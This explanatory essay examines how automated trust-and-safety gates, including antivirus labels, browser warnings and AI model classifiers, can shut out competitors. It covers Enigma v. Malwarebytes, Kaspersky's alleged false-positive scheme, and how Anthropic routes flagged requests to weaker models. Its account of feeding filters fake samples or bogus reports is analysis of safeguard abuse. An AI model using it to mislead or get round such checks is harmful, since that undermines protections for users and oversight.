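# Automated trust and safety systems used as tools of competitive exclusion

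## How can a safety system shut out a competitor?

A safety gate is an automated check that allows a product, message, link or request, attaches a warning to it, or blocks it. Examples include spam filters, antivirus programs, browser download warnings, app store review and the abuse filters on AI models. The company that runs a gate, the gate owner, often sells something that competes with what the gate inspects. In 1998 Blue Mountain Arts (legally Hartford House), a free greeting card site, complained that a test version of Microsoft's e-mail program was sending its cards to the junk folder just as Microsoft opened its own card site. That December a California court ordered Microsoft to tell Blue Mountain how to get its cards into the inbox. The court gave no reasons, according to Martin Samson's note on *Hartford House, Ltd. v. Microsoft Corporation, et al*, so the order doesn't establish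 whether Microsoft deliberately targeted a rival or merely built a poor filter.

When a safety system wrongly blocks a rival's product, it is hard to tell from outside whether the cause is malice, a badly written rule, an understaffed appeals team or bad luck. Distinguishing these causes takes some knowledge of how the system works, because its owner's interests can influence it at several points. Most of these points are outside the classifier, the program that scores how likely an item is to be harmful.

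### From written policy to appeal

A safety system starts from a written policy that defines harm. Microsoft's published criteria for "potentially unwanted applications", programs that fall short of malware, cover software that behaves differently when a security product is present. They also cover installers that offer to add a second program not digitally signed by the same company (a signature ties a file to its publisher). The installer rule has an obvious purpose, since people who click through an installer often don't know what else they are agreeing to. But it also spares a large company that signs everything it ships, while restricting a small one that relies on income from carrying a partner's program. This effect isn't evidence of why Microsoft wrote the rule, because a company could write the same rule whether or not it wanted to disadvantage smaller competitors.

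At Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, whoever writes the rules for a safety classifier largely decides what it will flag. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that, to narrow the biology filter on its model Claude Fable 5, the company rewrote a list of rules on what to allow and what to block, produced training examples from those rules and retrained the classifier on them.

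Next the gate gathers signals, the facts it will use to judge an item. *CAMP* (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google did this for downloads in its Chrome browser, where the system then protected 200 million users. The browser first compares the download's address with a list of known malware sites. If it finds no match, it checks whether this type of file could do damage, and then whether the file comes from a domain or signer on a list of trusted publishers. It allows files from trusted publishers without further checks. For the remaining 30% or so of downloads, the browser sends Google the file's address, the pages that led to it, its size, its fingerprint and its signature, but not the file itself. The server then classifies the file as benign, malicious or unknown.

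An owner's self-interest is easy to miss in the trusted list. Items on the list skip the classifier, so observers can't learn from the classifier's error rate which products were exempt. Google's engineers derived their list from reputation data, but another owner could fill one by hand and start with its own products, for the legitimate reason that it knows where they came from. A system can also use signals from competitors. Microsoft's criteria include "poor industry reputation", which means that security companies it trusts already detect the program. Pooling knowledge this way is sensible, but a vendor may end up treating another vendor's mistake as evidence.

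The classifier turns signals into a score, using patterns learned from examples labelled harmful or harmless. Rajab's team labelled its examples with one of Google's own analysis systems, which the team tuned to produce fewer false positives (harmless items that a gate flags or blocks), even though it then missed more harmful items. The headline accuracy of close to 99% measures agreement with that system, so it cannot reveal mistakes that both systems make. An owner that trains its classifier on thousands of its own clean programs and only a handful of a rival's will probably misjudge the rival's programs more often, even if nobody changes a setting.

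A system's verdict depends on more than its classifier. According to the testing laboratory AV-Comparatives (2026), two antivirus products running the same licensed detection engine can produce different numbers of false positives because their makers choose different settings or keep different lists of clean files. Updates may also take longer to reach the companies that license an engine than the company that owns it, which could put licensees at a disadvantage if they compete with the owner.

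The gate acts when a score exceeds a threshold. The owner sets the threshold by weighing false positives against false negatives, and it is hard to keep financial interests out of that decision.

How a safety system acts on an item matters nearly as much as whether it acts. It can block the item, warn about it, move it somewhere people seldom look or, at an AI company, answer a flagged request with a weaker model than the one the user chose. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, requests that its classifiers flag for offensive hacking, risky biology or certain kinds of AI development go to a weaker model. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get no answer, because the company treats them as distillation, the training of one model on a stronger model's outputs. A company could reserve its harshest action for whatever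 its competitors do to shut them out, but it could equally do so because that threat really is the worst.

A hidden restriction can hurt a competitor more than an open refusal, because people who don't know that a safety system intervened will blame the product, and no one will appeal a decision they don't know about. The court in Blue Mountain's case made Microsoft post a warning that its filter might catch legitimate mail. Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with building AI models without telling users, and agreed to make the fallback visible after researchers objected, Fortune (2026) reported.

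Finally, an owner can harm competitors by neglecting appeals. Google acknowledges that its Safe Browsing lists of dangerous sites may include safe ones, and it offers a form for reporting the mistake. Microsoft's position is less clear. On one page, it invites people to submit unknown software so that the system can start establishing its reputation, but in its guidance on download warnings, it tells developers that they have no way to request a reputation review that would reach ordinary consumers. An appeals desk costs the owner money, while much of the benefit of a good one goes to others, sometimes competitors, so it can end up understaffed even if the owner doesn't intend to exclude anyone.

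### Five routes to exclusion

Put together, these parts can shut out a rival in five ways.

- The owner targets a rival deliberately. Blue Mountain alleged this, accusing Microsoft of acting with "specific intent" to disrupt its business.
- The owner drafts rules that catch what rivals do. The security firm Enigma accused its competitor Malwarebytes of this after Malwarebytes labelled Enigma's programs as threats.
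- The owner's gain tilts the threshold. Meta would block a small advertiser after as few as eight flags for financial fraud, while some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes and stay, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters drew on for their Pulitzer-winning reports; here the tilt favoured good customers.
- The owner neglects errors that hurt only rivals. A software company whose harmless installer sets off a warning may wait months for it to stop.
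- Outsiders feed a neutral gate false reports. Two men in Vietnam, Google says, had their competitors' pages removed from its search results by sending it bogus copyright claims.

Only some of these cases involve pretext, which means giving safety as the reason for an act when the real reason is something else. Deliberate targeting does if the owner cites safety to justify it. Rules drafted around rivals may or may not, and their drafters may have had both safety and competitive motives. A tilted threshold is even harder to classify. The blocked item may in fact be risky, and the engineer who tuned the threshold may have been thinking about revenue rather than any particular competitor. In that case, the safety reason is true but incomplete. An owner that neglects errors usually hasn't lied about them. When outsiders send false reports, they are deceiving the owner.

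Intent and effect need to be assessed separately because they rest on different evidence. Effect is measured by counting who was blocked, how often and how much they lost, while evidence of intent comes from memos, testimony and the order of events. Courts and regulators have their own tests for pretext, which give weight to evidence of intent. A rival that can prove only that it lost customers has proved an effect, and may deserve a remedy for that alone, but it has not proved that the safety justification was a pretext.

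The copyright case is an unusually clear example because Google had no visible stake in the outcome. Copyright removal is not strictly a safety gate, but it works like one. In its complaint, Google (2023) alleged that the defendants had opened at least 65 accounts and sent thousands of false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses to target competitors. Google wrote in *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* that the scheme took down more than 100,000 businesses' websites and cost them millions of dollars. Google's figures were never tested at trial because the defendants never appeared. In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), the federal court granted a default judgment and permanently barred them from sending notices based on false ownership claims.

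The antivirus industry offers a less clear example, because the weakness is documented but an intent to exploit it has not been established. *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, an August 2015 Reuters story carried by iTnews, reported that two former employees accused the Russian firm Kaspersky Lab of spending a decade tricking rivals' products, including those of Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into flagging harmless files. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied the accusation but acknowledged one experiment from 2010, which it had made public at the time. It had uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines and shares the results. The Reuters account, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2015), puts the number of files at ten and says that as many as 14 security companies declared them dangerous within a week and a half.

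Boris Sharov, chief executive of Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity that his firm had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were clean. He said seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of all the products did. Vendors were evidently copying each other's verdicts, so a false report could spread on its own. The allegation that people at Kaspersky used this to hurt competitors rests on anonymous former staff. The company says it was among the victims in 2012, when an unknown party uploaded bad files.

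### How a gain moves the threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out where a threshold should sit when one kind of error costs more than the other. Let $p$ be the probability that an item is harmful. Blocking it is a mistake if it is harmless, which has probability $1-p$ and costs $C_{FP}$, the cost of a false positive. Letting it through is a mistake if it is harmful, which has probability $p$ and costs $C_{FN}$, the cost of a missed threat. A neutral owner blocks when the expected cost of blocking is no greater than the expected cost of letting the item through:

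$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} \le p\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) states Elkan's result in this form. With a loss of 10 for a false positive and 90 for a missed threat, the threshold for blocking a file is a 0.10 probability that it is harmful. Even a neutral owner will therefore block some files that are nine times likelier to be harmless than harmful. Elkan gives the example of a bank, which can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

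Now suppose the item belongs to a rival, and each block brings the owner a gain $B$, say from users who give up on the rival's program and install the owner's. The gain arrives whether or not the file was harmful, so it comes off the cost of blocking in both cases:

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} - B \le p\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{C_{FP}-B}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If $B$ is 5, the threshold drops from 0.10 to 0.05. The system then blocks a rival's file with a 7% chance of being harmful but passes anyone else's file with the same score. If $B$ reaches 10, the threshold is zero and the owner does best by blocking everything the rival makes. Elkan gives the general rule that once blocking a harmless item is no worse than passing it, the optimal policy is to label every item harmful.

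It is hard to infer an owner's motive from its threshold. Suppose $B$ is zero again, so the owner gains nothing from blocking a rival, but it ignores half the cost of a wrong block because the rival and its customers bear that half. Its threshold becomes 5/95, or about 0.053, which is only about a quarter of a percentage point from the threshold of the owner that gains from blocking. This indifference is plausible, since the costs of a wrong block often fall on someone else. Anthropic, for instance, charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers refuse before the model has produced any output. It does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and says that its false positive rates are lowest in those categories.

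High stakes lower an owner's threshold for blocking, as greed does. If the harm assigned to a missed threat rises from 90 to 9,990, a neutral owner's threshold falls to 0.001. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it reasoned that misuse could be catastrophic, and it accepted that many legitimate users would get a weaker model in the meantime. An August 2026 update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Drug developers and professional biologists still hit the filter, and Anthropic has promised them trusted access, under which vetted organisations get a model with some safeguards removed.

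Meta documents described by Reuters are evidence that revenue can affect enforcement thresholds, though in this case the system was too lenient. Meta required 95% certainty of fraud before banning an advertiser, according to the documents. Under Elkan's formula, a neutral owner would choose 95% only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser did 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudster in place. Meta charged suspected scammers below that threshold higher advertising rates. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the documents a selective view and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. This case does not involve shutting out a rival, but a company that considers revenue when admitting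 advertisers would have to make some effort to ignore it when excluding competitors.

### Errors without malice

Even an accurate, impartial safety system will flag many harmless items, because harmless items far outnumber harmful ones. If 100 of 100,000 files are malicious, a classifier that catches 99% of malicious files will find 99 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless files, it will raise about 500 false alarms, so about five in six of its roughly 599 alarms will be wrong.

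Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did the same calculation for systems that detect break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a small installation with a million log records a day, about 20 of them from real attacks. A detector that caught every attack would still need a false alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. The detection rate mattered much less, since at that false alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be genuine if the detector caught only 70% of attacks.

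A company that ships a new build every week through a gate with a 0.5% false positive rate has about a 23% chance of at least one wrong flag in a year, if the errors are independent. (They aren't quite, because successive builds resemble each other and errors come in clusters.) With twenty such companies, at least one is nearly certain to be wrongly flagged within the year. Professional testers also expect some mistakes. In its *False Alarm Test September 2025*, AV-Comparatives tolerates ten false alarms in its set of clean files before it marks an antivirus product down. One wrongly blocked rival is therefore weak evidence of malice. The evidence would be stronger if the gate flagged that rival's harmless files at a higher rate than similar files from other companies.

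### Why newcomers fare worst

Some safety systems treat one group worse than others, predictably and by design, without being aimed at a rival. Reputation systems accept items that have been widely used for a long time and warn about unknown ones. Microsoft's SmartScreen, which checks downloads on Windows, considers the reputation of both the publisher and the file. It warns users about a new file from a publisher without an established reputation until enough people have installed the file without trouble. Microsoft gives no exact figure but tells developers that this can take "several weeks and hundreds of clean installs". If the developer does not sign its files, each new version has to build its reputation from scratch.

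Warning users about unfamiliar files makes sense for security. Attackers can alter a malicious program or move it to a new address faster than anyone can update a list of bad ones, so new malware often arrives as a file nobody has seen before. Rajab and colleagues found that an "unknown" verdict alone was a good predictor of malware in most cases, and Chrome therefore warned about unknown files and offered to delete them. But a start-up's first release is also unknown, and a system that judges by reputation alone cannot distinguish it from a newly disguised virus. The warning also deters some of the users whose installs would have built the reputation needed to remove it.

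Small publishers can fall back into this position after years in business. A German maker of research software, posting on Microsoft's support forum as audiotranskription (2026), reported that its installers had set off the Windows warning for more than four months after it renewed its signing certificate, although the old certificate had full reputation and no antivirus product detected anything wrong. The post does not suggest any rivalry, and it is better evidence of the months of warnings than of how Microsoft handles appeals, because the firm had asked for a review of its installer only three days earlier.

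The one sure way to avoid a SmartScreen warning is to publish through Microsoft's own store, because Microsoft re-signs store apps and SmartScreen never warns about them. Microsoft has a security reason to trust files that carry its own signature, but the arrangement also gives every small developer a reason to distribute through Microsoft, even if nobody at the company planned it.

### The attacks are real

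The threats these systems are meant to block are real. During six months of 2012, Chrome's system caught about five million malware downloads a month that Google's existing list of dangerous sites had missed. Meta's staff estimated in 2024 that its users saw 15 billion high-risk scam advertisements a day, and in 2025 that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. Any remedy that makes companies afraid to block will let more malware and scams through.

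Missed threats and false alarms also hurt a system's owner. When Meta had few people to spare for fighting scams, it assigned them to the ones that impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those threatened to drive away users and revenue. An antivirus maker whose product raises too many false alarms scores lower in published tests. Owners therefore have good reason to keep their overall error rates down, but this protects a single small competitor much less. Hardly anyone abandons Windows over a warning on one unfamiliar installer, and the company that made the installer loses the sales.

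## May a security company label a rival's product a threat?

A software company that loses sales because of a security warning can sue whoever issued it, but in the United States it faces two obstacles. A 1996 law shields makers of filtering software, and a word like "threat" may be only an opinion, which nobody can prove false. Enigma Software, a Florida company that sells programs for finding and removing malware, argued over both points with its competitor Malwarebytes from 2016 to 2024 without either side having to prove anything.

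### What makes a program "potentially unwanted"

Malwarebytes classified Enigma's products as "potentially unwanted programs" (PUPs), a category for software that misleads or pesters people but isn't a virus. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malwarebytes Wins Legal Tussle Against Alleged PUP-Maker* explains that people often download such programs willingly, but only because they come bundled with an application people want. The category also includes scareware, which alarms people about harmless things to get them to buy a fix.

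In October 2016 Malwarebytes announced that it was getting tougher on these programs and listed eight of its criteria. Judge Patrick Bumatay copied the list into his dissent in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2023), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. A few criteria concern what a program does to a computer, such as changing browser settings without good reason or being hard to remove. Others concern how its maker sells it, and cover misleading advertising, deceptive bundling and aggressive behaviour around purchases. The list also includes "predominantly negative feedback or ratings from the user community", and another criterion is simply that the program "diminishes user experience". Malwarebytes added that it would sometimes list a questionable program that met none of these criteria ("we use our judgment"),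 that it sometimes got things wrong, and that developers could write in to ask for reconsideration.

An analyst who calls a program a virus can point to the code that steals passwords, but no line of code makes a program unwanted. A security company therefore has a lot of discretion over which programs it labels unwanted. A rule against bad reviews, for example, catches any rival with enough unhappy customers, even if its program steals nothing. But a company that gave up such criteria would have to let through programs that hijack a browser's search page or frighten pensioners into paying for a useless clean-up, which its customers bought the product partly to block.

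### The law that protects filters

In 1995 a New York court decided that the online service Prodigy could be liable for what its users posted, because it screened posts and so had taken on responsibility for any it missed. This meant that a service that screened nothing faced less legal risk. Congress thought this perverse and reversed it in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

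Section 230(c)(2), the part that matters for safety gates, has two halves. Under subparagraph (A), a provider or user of an online service isn't liable for restricting access, in good faith, to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". Subparagraph (B) covers anyone who gives other people the technical means to restrict the same material, and doesn't mention good faith. A website that deletes a post would rely on (A), and a company that sells blocking software would rely on (B).

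The Ninth Circuit first applied (B) to security software in *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009). Zango gave people free videos and games if they agreed to see advertisements while they browsed. Kaspersky's software classified Zango's programs as adware. Zango said this made them unusable because the warnings kept coming back after users dismissed them. It said McAfee, Norton and Webroot also told users about its programs but let them ignore the notice. Kaspersky had reason to be wary, because in 2006 Zango had settled a Federal Trade Commission investigation into deceptive practices. Zango admitted no wrongdoing but had to get people's express consent before installing anything and provide a working way to uninstall.

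The court held that Kaspersky's American distributor was immune, noting that a customer who disliked the way its software blocked things could remove it and buy a less restrictive product. The court did not decide how much discretion a filter maker has, because Zango waited until its final brief to argue that its own software wasn't "objectionable" and that the law required good faith.

Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried that a company could "abuse that immunity to block content for anticompetitive purposes". Fisher gave the example of a browser that filters search results to hide sites critical of its maker or favourable to its maker's competitors. Users who don't know about the blocking can't switch products to escape it and won't complain to the blocked company. Fisher doubted that Congress had meant to protect such blocking, and suggested that immunity could be limited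 to blocking that is done in good faith or that is consistent with what the user has chosen.

### Eight quiet years, then a label

For eight years after Malwarebytes started in 2008, its software and Enigma's did not flag each other. According to the Northern District of California's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (2024), Malwarebytes revised its criteria on 5 October 2016, and its products began to identify SpyHunter 4, Enigma's main malware remover, and RegHunter 2, Enigma's privacy and clean-up tool, as potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) and threats. Enigma sued in New York two days later, and a judge there transferred the case to California.

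Most of the detail comes from Enigma's complaint. Every ruling in this dispute up to 2024 came at the motion-to-dismiss stage, when a judge must assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decide only whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes' software quarantined its programs, and quarantined them again at the next launch if a user restored them. In October 2016, Malwarebytes bought AdwCleaner, a tool for removing adware that had not previously flagged Enigma's programs. After the purchase, AdwCleaner flagged them and preselected them for removal. In December, Enigma responded with what it called a "Countermeasure", an installer for SpyHunter that disabled Malwarebytes' products. Malwarebytes then blocked all of Enigma's web addresses as malicious, but later stopped. An Enigma affiliate released SpyHunter 5 in June 2018, and Malwarebytes'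 software was flagging it within about two months. The affiliate asked why and, it says, never got a formal explanation.

Malwarebytes defended its labels on safety grounds throughout. It called SpyHunter and RegHunter scareware, meaning programs that present ordinary cookies and system files as dangers "to convince users their systems have problems". It said it had toughened its criteria because developers kept altering their software to evade the old ones. It also said that users who wanted Enigma's programs could exclude them from its scans, but Enigma replied that the default settings made this nearly impossible.

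### Is the filter maker immune?

Judge Edward Davila dismissed the case on 7 November 2017. He read *Zango* to mean that a filter maker could block anything it considered objectionable, regardless of its reasons. The next day, Malwarebytes (2017) said the court had recognized that the law protected it from all of Enigma's claims.

The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019). Judge Mary Schroeder wrote that *Zango* had settled who could have immunity but had left open what they could block and why. Zango and Kaspersky also weren't competitors. One of Section 230's stated aims is to preserve a "vibrant and competitive free market" for the internet, so Schroeder concluded that Congress could not have wanted to help software companies drive each other out of business. The immunity therefore doesn't cover blocking that stems from "anticompetitive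 animus".

The ruling still leaves a company immune when it blocks a competitor's program because the program deceives people. Enigma had asked the court to limit "otherwise objectionable" to material resembling the sex and violence listed beside it, but the majority refused, saying that spam, malware and adware could fairly count. Malwarebytes said it had blocked Enigma's programs because they were deceptive. Enigma alleged that this explanation was a cover, and at that stage the allegation was enough for the case to proceed.

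Judge Johnnie Rawlinson, dissenting, found nothing in Section 230 that treats competitors differently from anyone else. The law protects a provider that blocks material it "considers" objectionable, and Rawlinson wrote that if this is too broad, only Congress can narrow it. On the text alone, Rawlinson has the stronger argument. Subparagraph (B) has no good faith condition, although the one just before it does, and the majority based its limit on the law's statement of purposes. But a purely literal reading would also protect the browser maker in Fisher's example, and it is hard to believe that anyone in Congress meant to allow that.

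### Is "threat" a fact or an opinion?

The Supreme Court declined to hear Malwarebytes' appeal, and the case went back to Davila. Losing immunity didn't make Malwarebytes liable for anything. Enigma still had to show that labelling its products this way was a wrong of some kind, and its main claim was false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and unfair competition. That claim has five elements:

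- the defendant made a false statement of fact in a commercial advertisement;
- the statement deceived, or tended to deceive, a substantial part of its audience;
- the deception was likely to influence what people bought;
- the statement entered interstate commerce;
- it injured the plaintiff, or was likely to.

In 2021 Davila dismissed the case again, this time on the first element, ruling that the labels were opinions. Malwarebytes's press release approvingly quoted the ruling's statement that users know the published criteria behind the company's opinion of a program and can take the program out of quarantine if they disagree.

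In June 2023 the appeals court again reversed by two to one. All three judges agreed that "potentially unwanted program" was too vague to be false, but they split over "malicious" and "threat". Judge Richard Clifton, for the majority, wrote that ordinary users would take these words from a security company to mean malware, and that whether a program is malware is largely a matter of fact. Dictionaries define malware by its author's intent to damage a computer or get into it without permission, and evidence can show whether someone had that intent. Clifton relied on an earlier case about a guide to nutritional supplements. The guide's star ratings were opinions, but its medal for meeting manufacturing and labelling standards was a factual claim, because a maker either met the standards or didn't. Enigma would have had no case if Malwarebytes had merely said that its own product was better.

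Bumatay's dissent examined each word separately. It noted that the US standards agency NIST lists at least 20 definitions of "threat". Malwarebytes had called Enigma's websites malicious, but never its programs, and its user guide warned that some items classed as threats "are not malicious". Bumatay added that a claim isn't factual just because it can be put as a yes-or-no question, since "Is green the best colour?" can be too.

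Goldman (2023), in *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, took the same side, writing that "threats lie on a spectrum." Eric Goldman teaches internet law at Santa Clara University and had filed a brief asking the court to reconsider its 2019 ruling. Rebecca Tushnet, who writes about advertising law, thought the outcome less surprising. She observed in *The fact/opinion divide* (2023) that courts are generally more willing to treat a claim as checkable when a company attacks a rival than when it praises itself.

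The two judges were partly addressing different questions. Bumatay is right that security people use "threat" for many things, and Clifton is probably right about how customers understand the word when a security scan shows it next to the name of a product they have just paid for. The majority's reading creates a problem for Malwarebytes, whose own guide describes PUPs as a class of "non-malware". If a jury decided that "threat" means malware, Malwarebytes would have trouble defending the word as true and would have to argue that users weren't misled.

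### Can a scan result be an advertisement?

Malwarebytes tried that, and also argued that a label inside a working product isn't an advertisement. Davila rejected both arguments in June 2024. Enigma alleged that most people who use Malwarebytes have the free version and that the company relies on it to sell the paid one. Malwarebytes showed its list of "threats" on the same screen as a button marked "Upgrade Now". Davila found the advertising question close but thought this was enough for the case to proceed. Another California judge had compared a free detection program to a consumer magazine, but that program had warned people about software whose maker wasn't a rival. To support its claim of deception, Enigma said that hundreds of customers had written in after seeing the labels, some asking why its software was "being detected as malware", and that people had cancelled orders and asked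 for refunds.

Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, objected that the reasoning would make every warning in a free trial an advertisement, including warnings about real viruses, and that the same label would change its legal status when the customer paid. Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?*, found the question harder and called Malwarebytes' free scan an edge case. A company that offers free samples of a database is selling more information, whereas the free scan promoted a paid service, the removal of programs.

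Goldman had predicted a year earlier that Davila would dismiss the case a third time. Instead Davila told Malwarebytes to answer the complaint by 20 June 2024. It was the first time in almost eight years that the company had failed to get the district court to dismiss the case. Discovery normally comes next. Each side must hand over documents and its employees can be questioned under oath, and this is the first stage likely to produce direct evidence about motive.

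### Does the exception help dubious vendors?

Goldman's main complaint about the 2019 ruling, as Pfefferkorn summarises it in *Amicus Brief of Cybersecurity Law Professors in Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes*, is that many programs that claim to fight threats are themselves rogue software, and honest vendors will hesitate to say so if they can be sued for it. The exception is especially useful to such programs because the maker of a fake virus scanner competes with antivirus companies, at least on paper, and so can allege anticompetitive animus more easily than the maker of a deceptive browser toolbar can. The antivirus maker ESET (2020) told the Supreme Court that the ruling would deter companies from developing strong filters and would reduce competition. A rival's filter might block ESET's own software, so the company evidently worried more about being sued over its labels than about rivals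 labelling its software a threat.

The majority reasoned that people choose a security product because they trust it to block what they would want blocked, and don't expect it to stifle competition by blocking valuable things. If the law protected such blocking, people would have less reason to use filters, and Section 230 was meant to encourage their use.

The procedural history supports Goldman's objection. Enigma got past immunity by pointing to an undisputed rivalry and alleging a bad motive, and Malwarebytes' account of scareware then made no difference until much later. Defending one label cost Malwarebytes eight years of lawyers' fees, which is a serious price. It is less clear whether vendors have stopped labelling each other. Goldman predicts that most will never again label a rival's product a threat, "even if those classifications are entirely appropriate", but gives no figures.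 Malwarebytes itself began flagging SpyHunter 5 while Enigma's suit was pending, although Davila's first ruling had by then gone in its favour.

The majority's answer also fits some of the facts. Customers who write in to ask why their security program is being flagged as an infection presumably didn't expect it. But the answer depends on whether the blocked program is "valuable". Users hadn't bargained for having a useful product blocked, but if SpyHunter was scareware, blocking it was exactly what they had installed Malwarebytes to do. The majority explained why anticompetitive blocking is bad but gave judges no way to recognise it early, and a case that depends on motive can seldom end before discovery.

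Fisher also suggested that blocking should be consistent with the user's choice. That test might be easier to apply, because a court can check whether the product announces the block and lets the user undo it. It wouldn't have ended this case quickly, since the companies disagree about whether the restore button worked. Fisher's example was a secretive browser, but the test is also weak when the block is disclosed, as Malwarebytes's was, because a user who believes the word "threat" won't press "Restore" even if the button works.

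### What no court found

No judge found in any ruling from 2017 to June 2024 that Malwarebytes flagged Enigma because it was a competitor. Enigma told customers in a notice, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Malwarebytes Scores Legal Win Over Enigma Software*, that Malwarebytes was blocking its programs "for what we believe are competitive reasons". Enigma didn't bring an antitrust claim, so no judge applied antitrust law's tests for pretext.

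The circumstances give some reason to suspect Malwarebytes' motives. Its software did not flag Enigma's products for eight years, then flagged the main ones as soon as Malwarebytes changed its criteria. At the time, Enigma was suing Bleeping Computer, a review site that had criticised SpyHunter and, Enigma alleged, earned commissions from Malwarebytes. Enigma had also subpoenaed Malwarebytes for evidence in that case, and Malwarebytes had given $5,000 to the site's legal defence, according to Techdirt's *Shady Anti-Spyware Developer Loses Lawsuit Against Competitor*. It also looks bad that AdwCleaner began flagging Enigma's products after Malwarebytes bought it.

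Each of these has an innocent explanation. A company that buys a scanner would apply its own criteria to it. Enigma's websites were distributing an installer that switched off Malwarebytes' product, which is enough to explain why Malwarebytes blocked them in December 2016. At least one other software company, PC Drivers Headquarters, also sued Malwarebytes over the PUP label, so Enigma wasn't the only target. On the Malwarebytes forum, a volunteer or associate with the title "Trusted Advisor" wrote that SpyHunter met many of the criteria, and mentioned reports of people being charged after cancelling. Techdirt, which has no apparent stake, describes SpyHunter as a subscription that renews automatically and requires payment before it cleans anything.

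Malwarebytes' own sales method resembles the one it condemns. SpyHunter 4's free version scanned the computer and offered a "Buy Now" link, and Malwarebytes' free version lists threats near an upgrade button. Even Goldman, who thinks Malwarebytes should have won in 2017, says the need to make consumers "act now" is one reason the consumer side of this industry is dubious. But according to Enigma's own complaint, Malwarebytes' free version still cleans an infected computer after the trial ends, whereas SpyHunter 4 kept its removal tools for paying customers.

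Malwarebytes may also have had mixed motives. Enigma alleged that it wanted both to retaliate for Enigma's lawsuit and to win sales. Bumatay thought this mix defeated one of Enigma's New York claims, which in his view required a defendant to act solely to do harm. The majority thought dishonest means would also suffice. The most useful evidence would show whether the 2016 criteria also caught pay-to-clean programs from companies that didn't compete with Malwarebytes, and whether anyone at Malwarebytes mentioned Enigma while drafting them.

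### Making a rival's filter misfire

A security company can also harm a rival by causing the rival's product to label harmless things as threats. In a 2015 Reuters report, anonymous former Kaspersky employees accused the company of doing this, and Kaspersky denied it.

If the accusation were true, the rule from the Enigma case would not help the software makers whose clean files were flagged. The companies whose products flagged the files would keep their immunity because they had been deceived and had no animus against anyone, while the company with the anticompetitive motive would not have labeled anything.

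Antivirus companies were copying each other's verdicts at the time, which made the alleged scheme plausible. This copying also matters in a dispute like Enigma's, where either side might cite the number of other security products that flag SpyHunter or let it pass. That number is good evidence only if the other vendors examined the program themselves.

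## What happens when a browser or phone warns users off a rival?

A Malwarebytes label reached only people who had chosen to install the program, but the warnings built into browsers and phones also reach people who never chose a security product. The companies that make these warnings also sell many other things. Google maintains a list of dangerous websites that several browsers use, and it runs the malware scanner on most Android phones. It also runs a photo service and the largest Android app store.

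### One list, several browsers

Google's Safe Browsing service finds dangerous websites so that browsers can warn people before a page opens. It looks for pages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing something, carry malware, or offer unwanted software. Google examines billions of addresses a day and finds thousands of newly unsafe sites, many of them legitimate sites that have been hacked, so a long, honest history can't exempt a site from checking.

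The Chromium Blog (2012) said that Google produced the list by automatically analyzing its entire web index. Google also takes reports from users and has a separate channel for anyone who submits more than a thousand addresses a month. It doesn't tell site owners exactly what makes a page look dangerous. More detail would help attackers, who already show Google's crawler a harmless page and their victims a harmful one. Google lists this trick among its main difficulties.

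The browser does most of the checking itself. It downloads a list of fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from unsafe addresses, and compares them with the fingerprint of the page the user wants. It also checks shortened forms of the page's address, because Google calculates some fingerprints from only part of an address, so one entry can cover everything under a domain. If nothing matches, Chrome can also run Chromium's phishing detection model on the page.

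Other companies can use the list too. Firefox has supported it since 2005, at first through an add-on, according to *How Safe Browsing works in Firefox* (2016). Sharing the list gives smaller browser makers protection they would struggle to build themselves. One of the arguments that helped Kaspersky in the *Zango* case was that customers who dislike a filter can switch to another. Sharing weakens that argument, because someone who leaves Chrome for Firefox will usually see the same red warning page.

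The owner of a flagged site has to sign up for Google Search Console, a free tool for people who run websites, and request a review. The tool shows the kind of harm and some of the addresses involved. The owner is then supposed to fix the problem and explain how, and Google warns that requests made without a fix will take longer. This process makes sense for a hacked site, but the owner of a harmless site has nothing to fix.

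### Immich: an alternative to Google Photos

Immich is a free, open-source program for storing and organising photos, which people run on their own computers or rented servers. Its makers present it as an alternative to Google Photos. In October 2025 browsers began showing red warning pages on every website under immich.cloud, a domain the project used for its own work. *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (Rasmussen, 2025) gives the team's account. A few users also complained of warnings on their own private copies of Immich.

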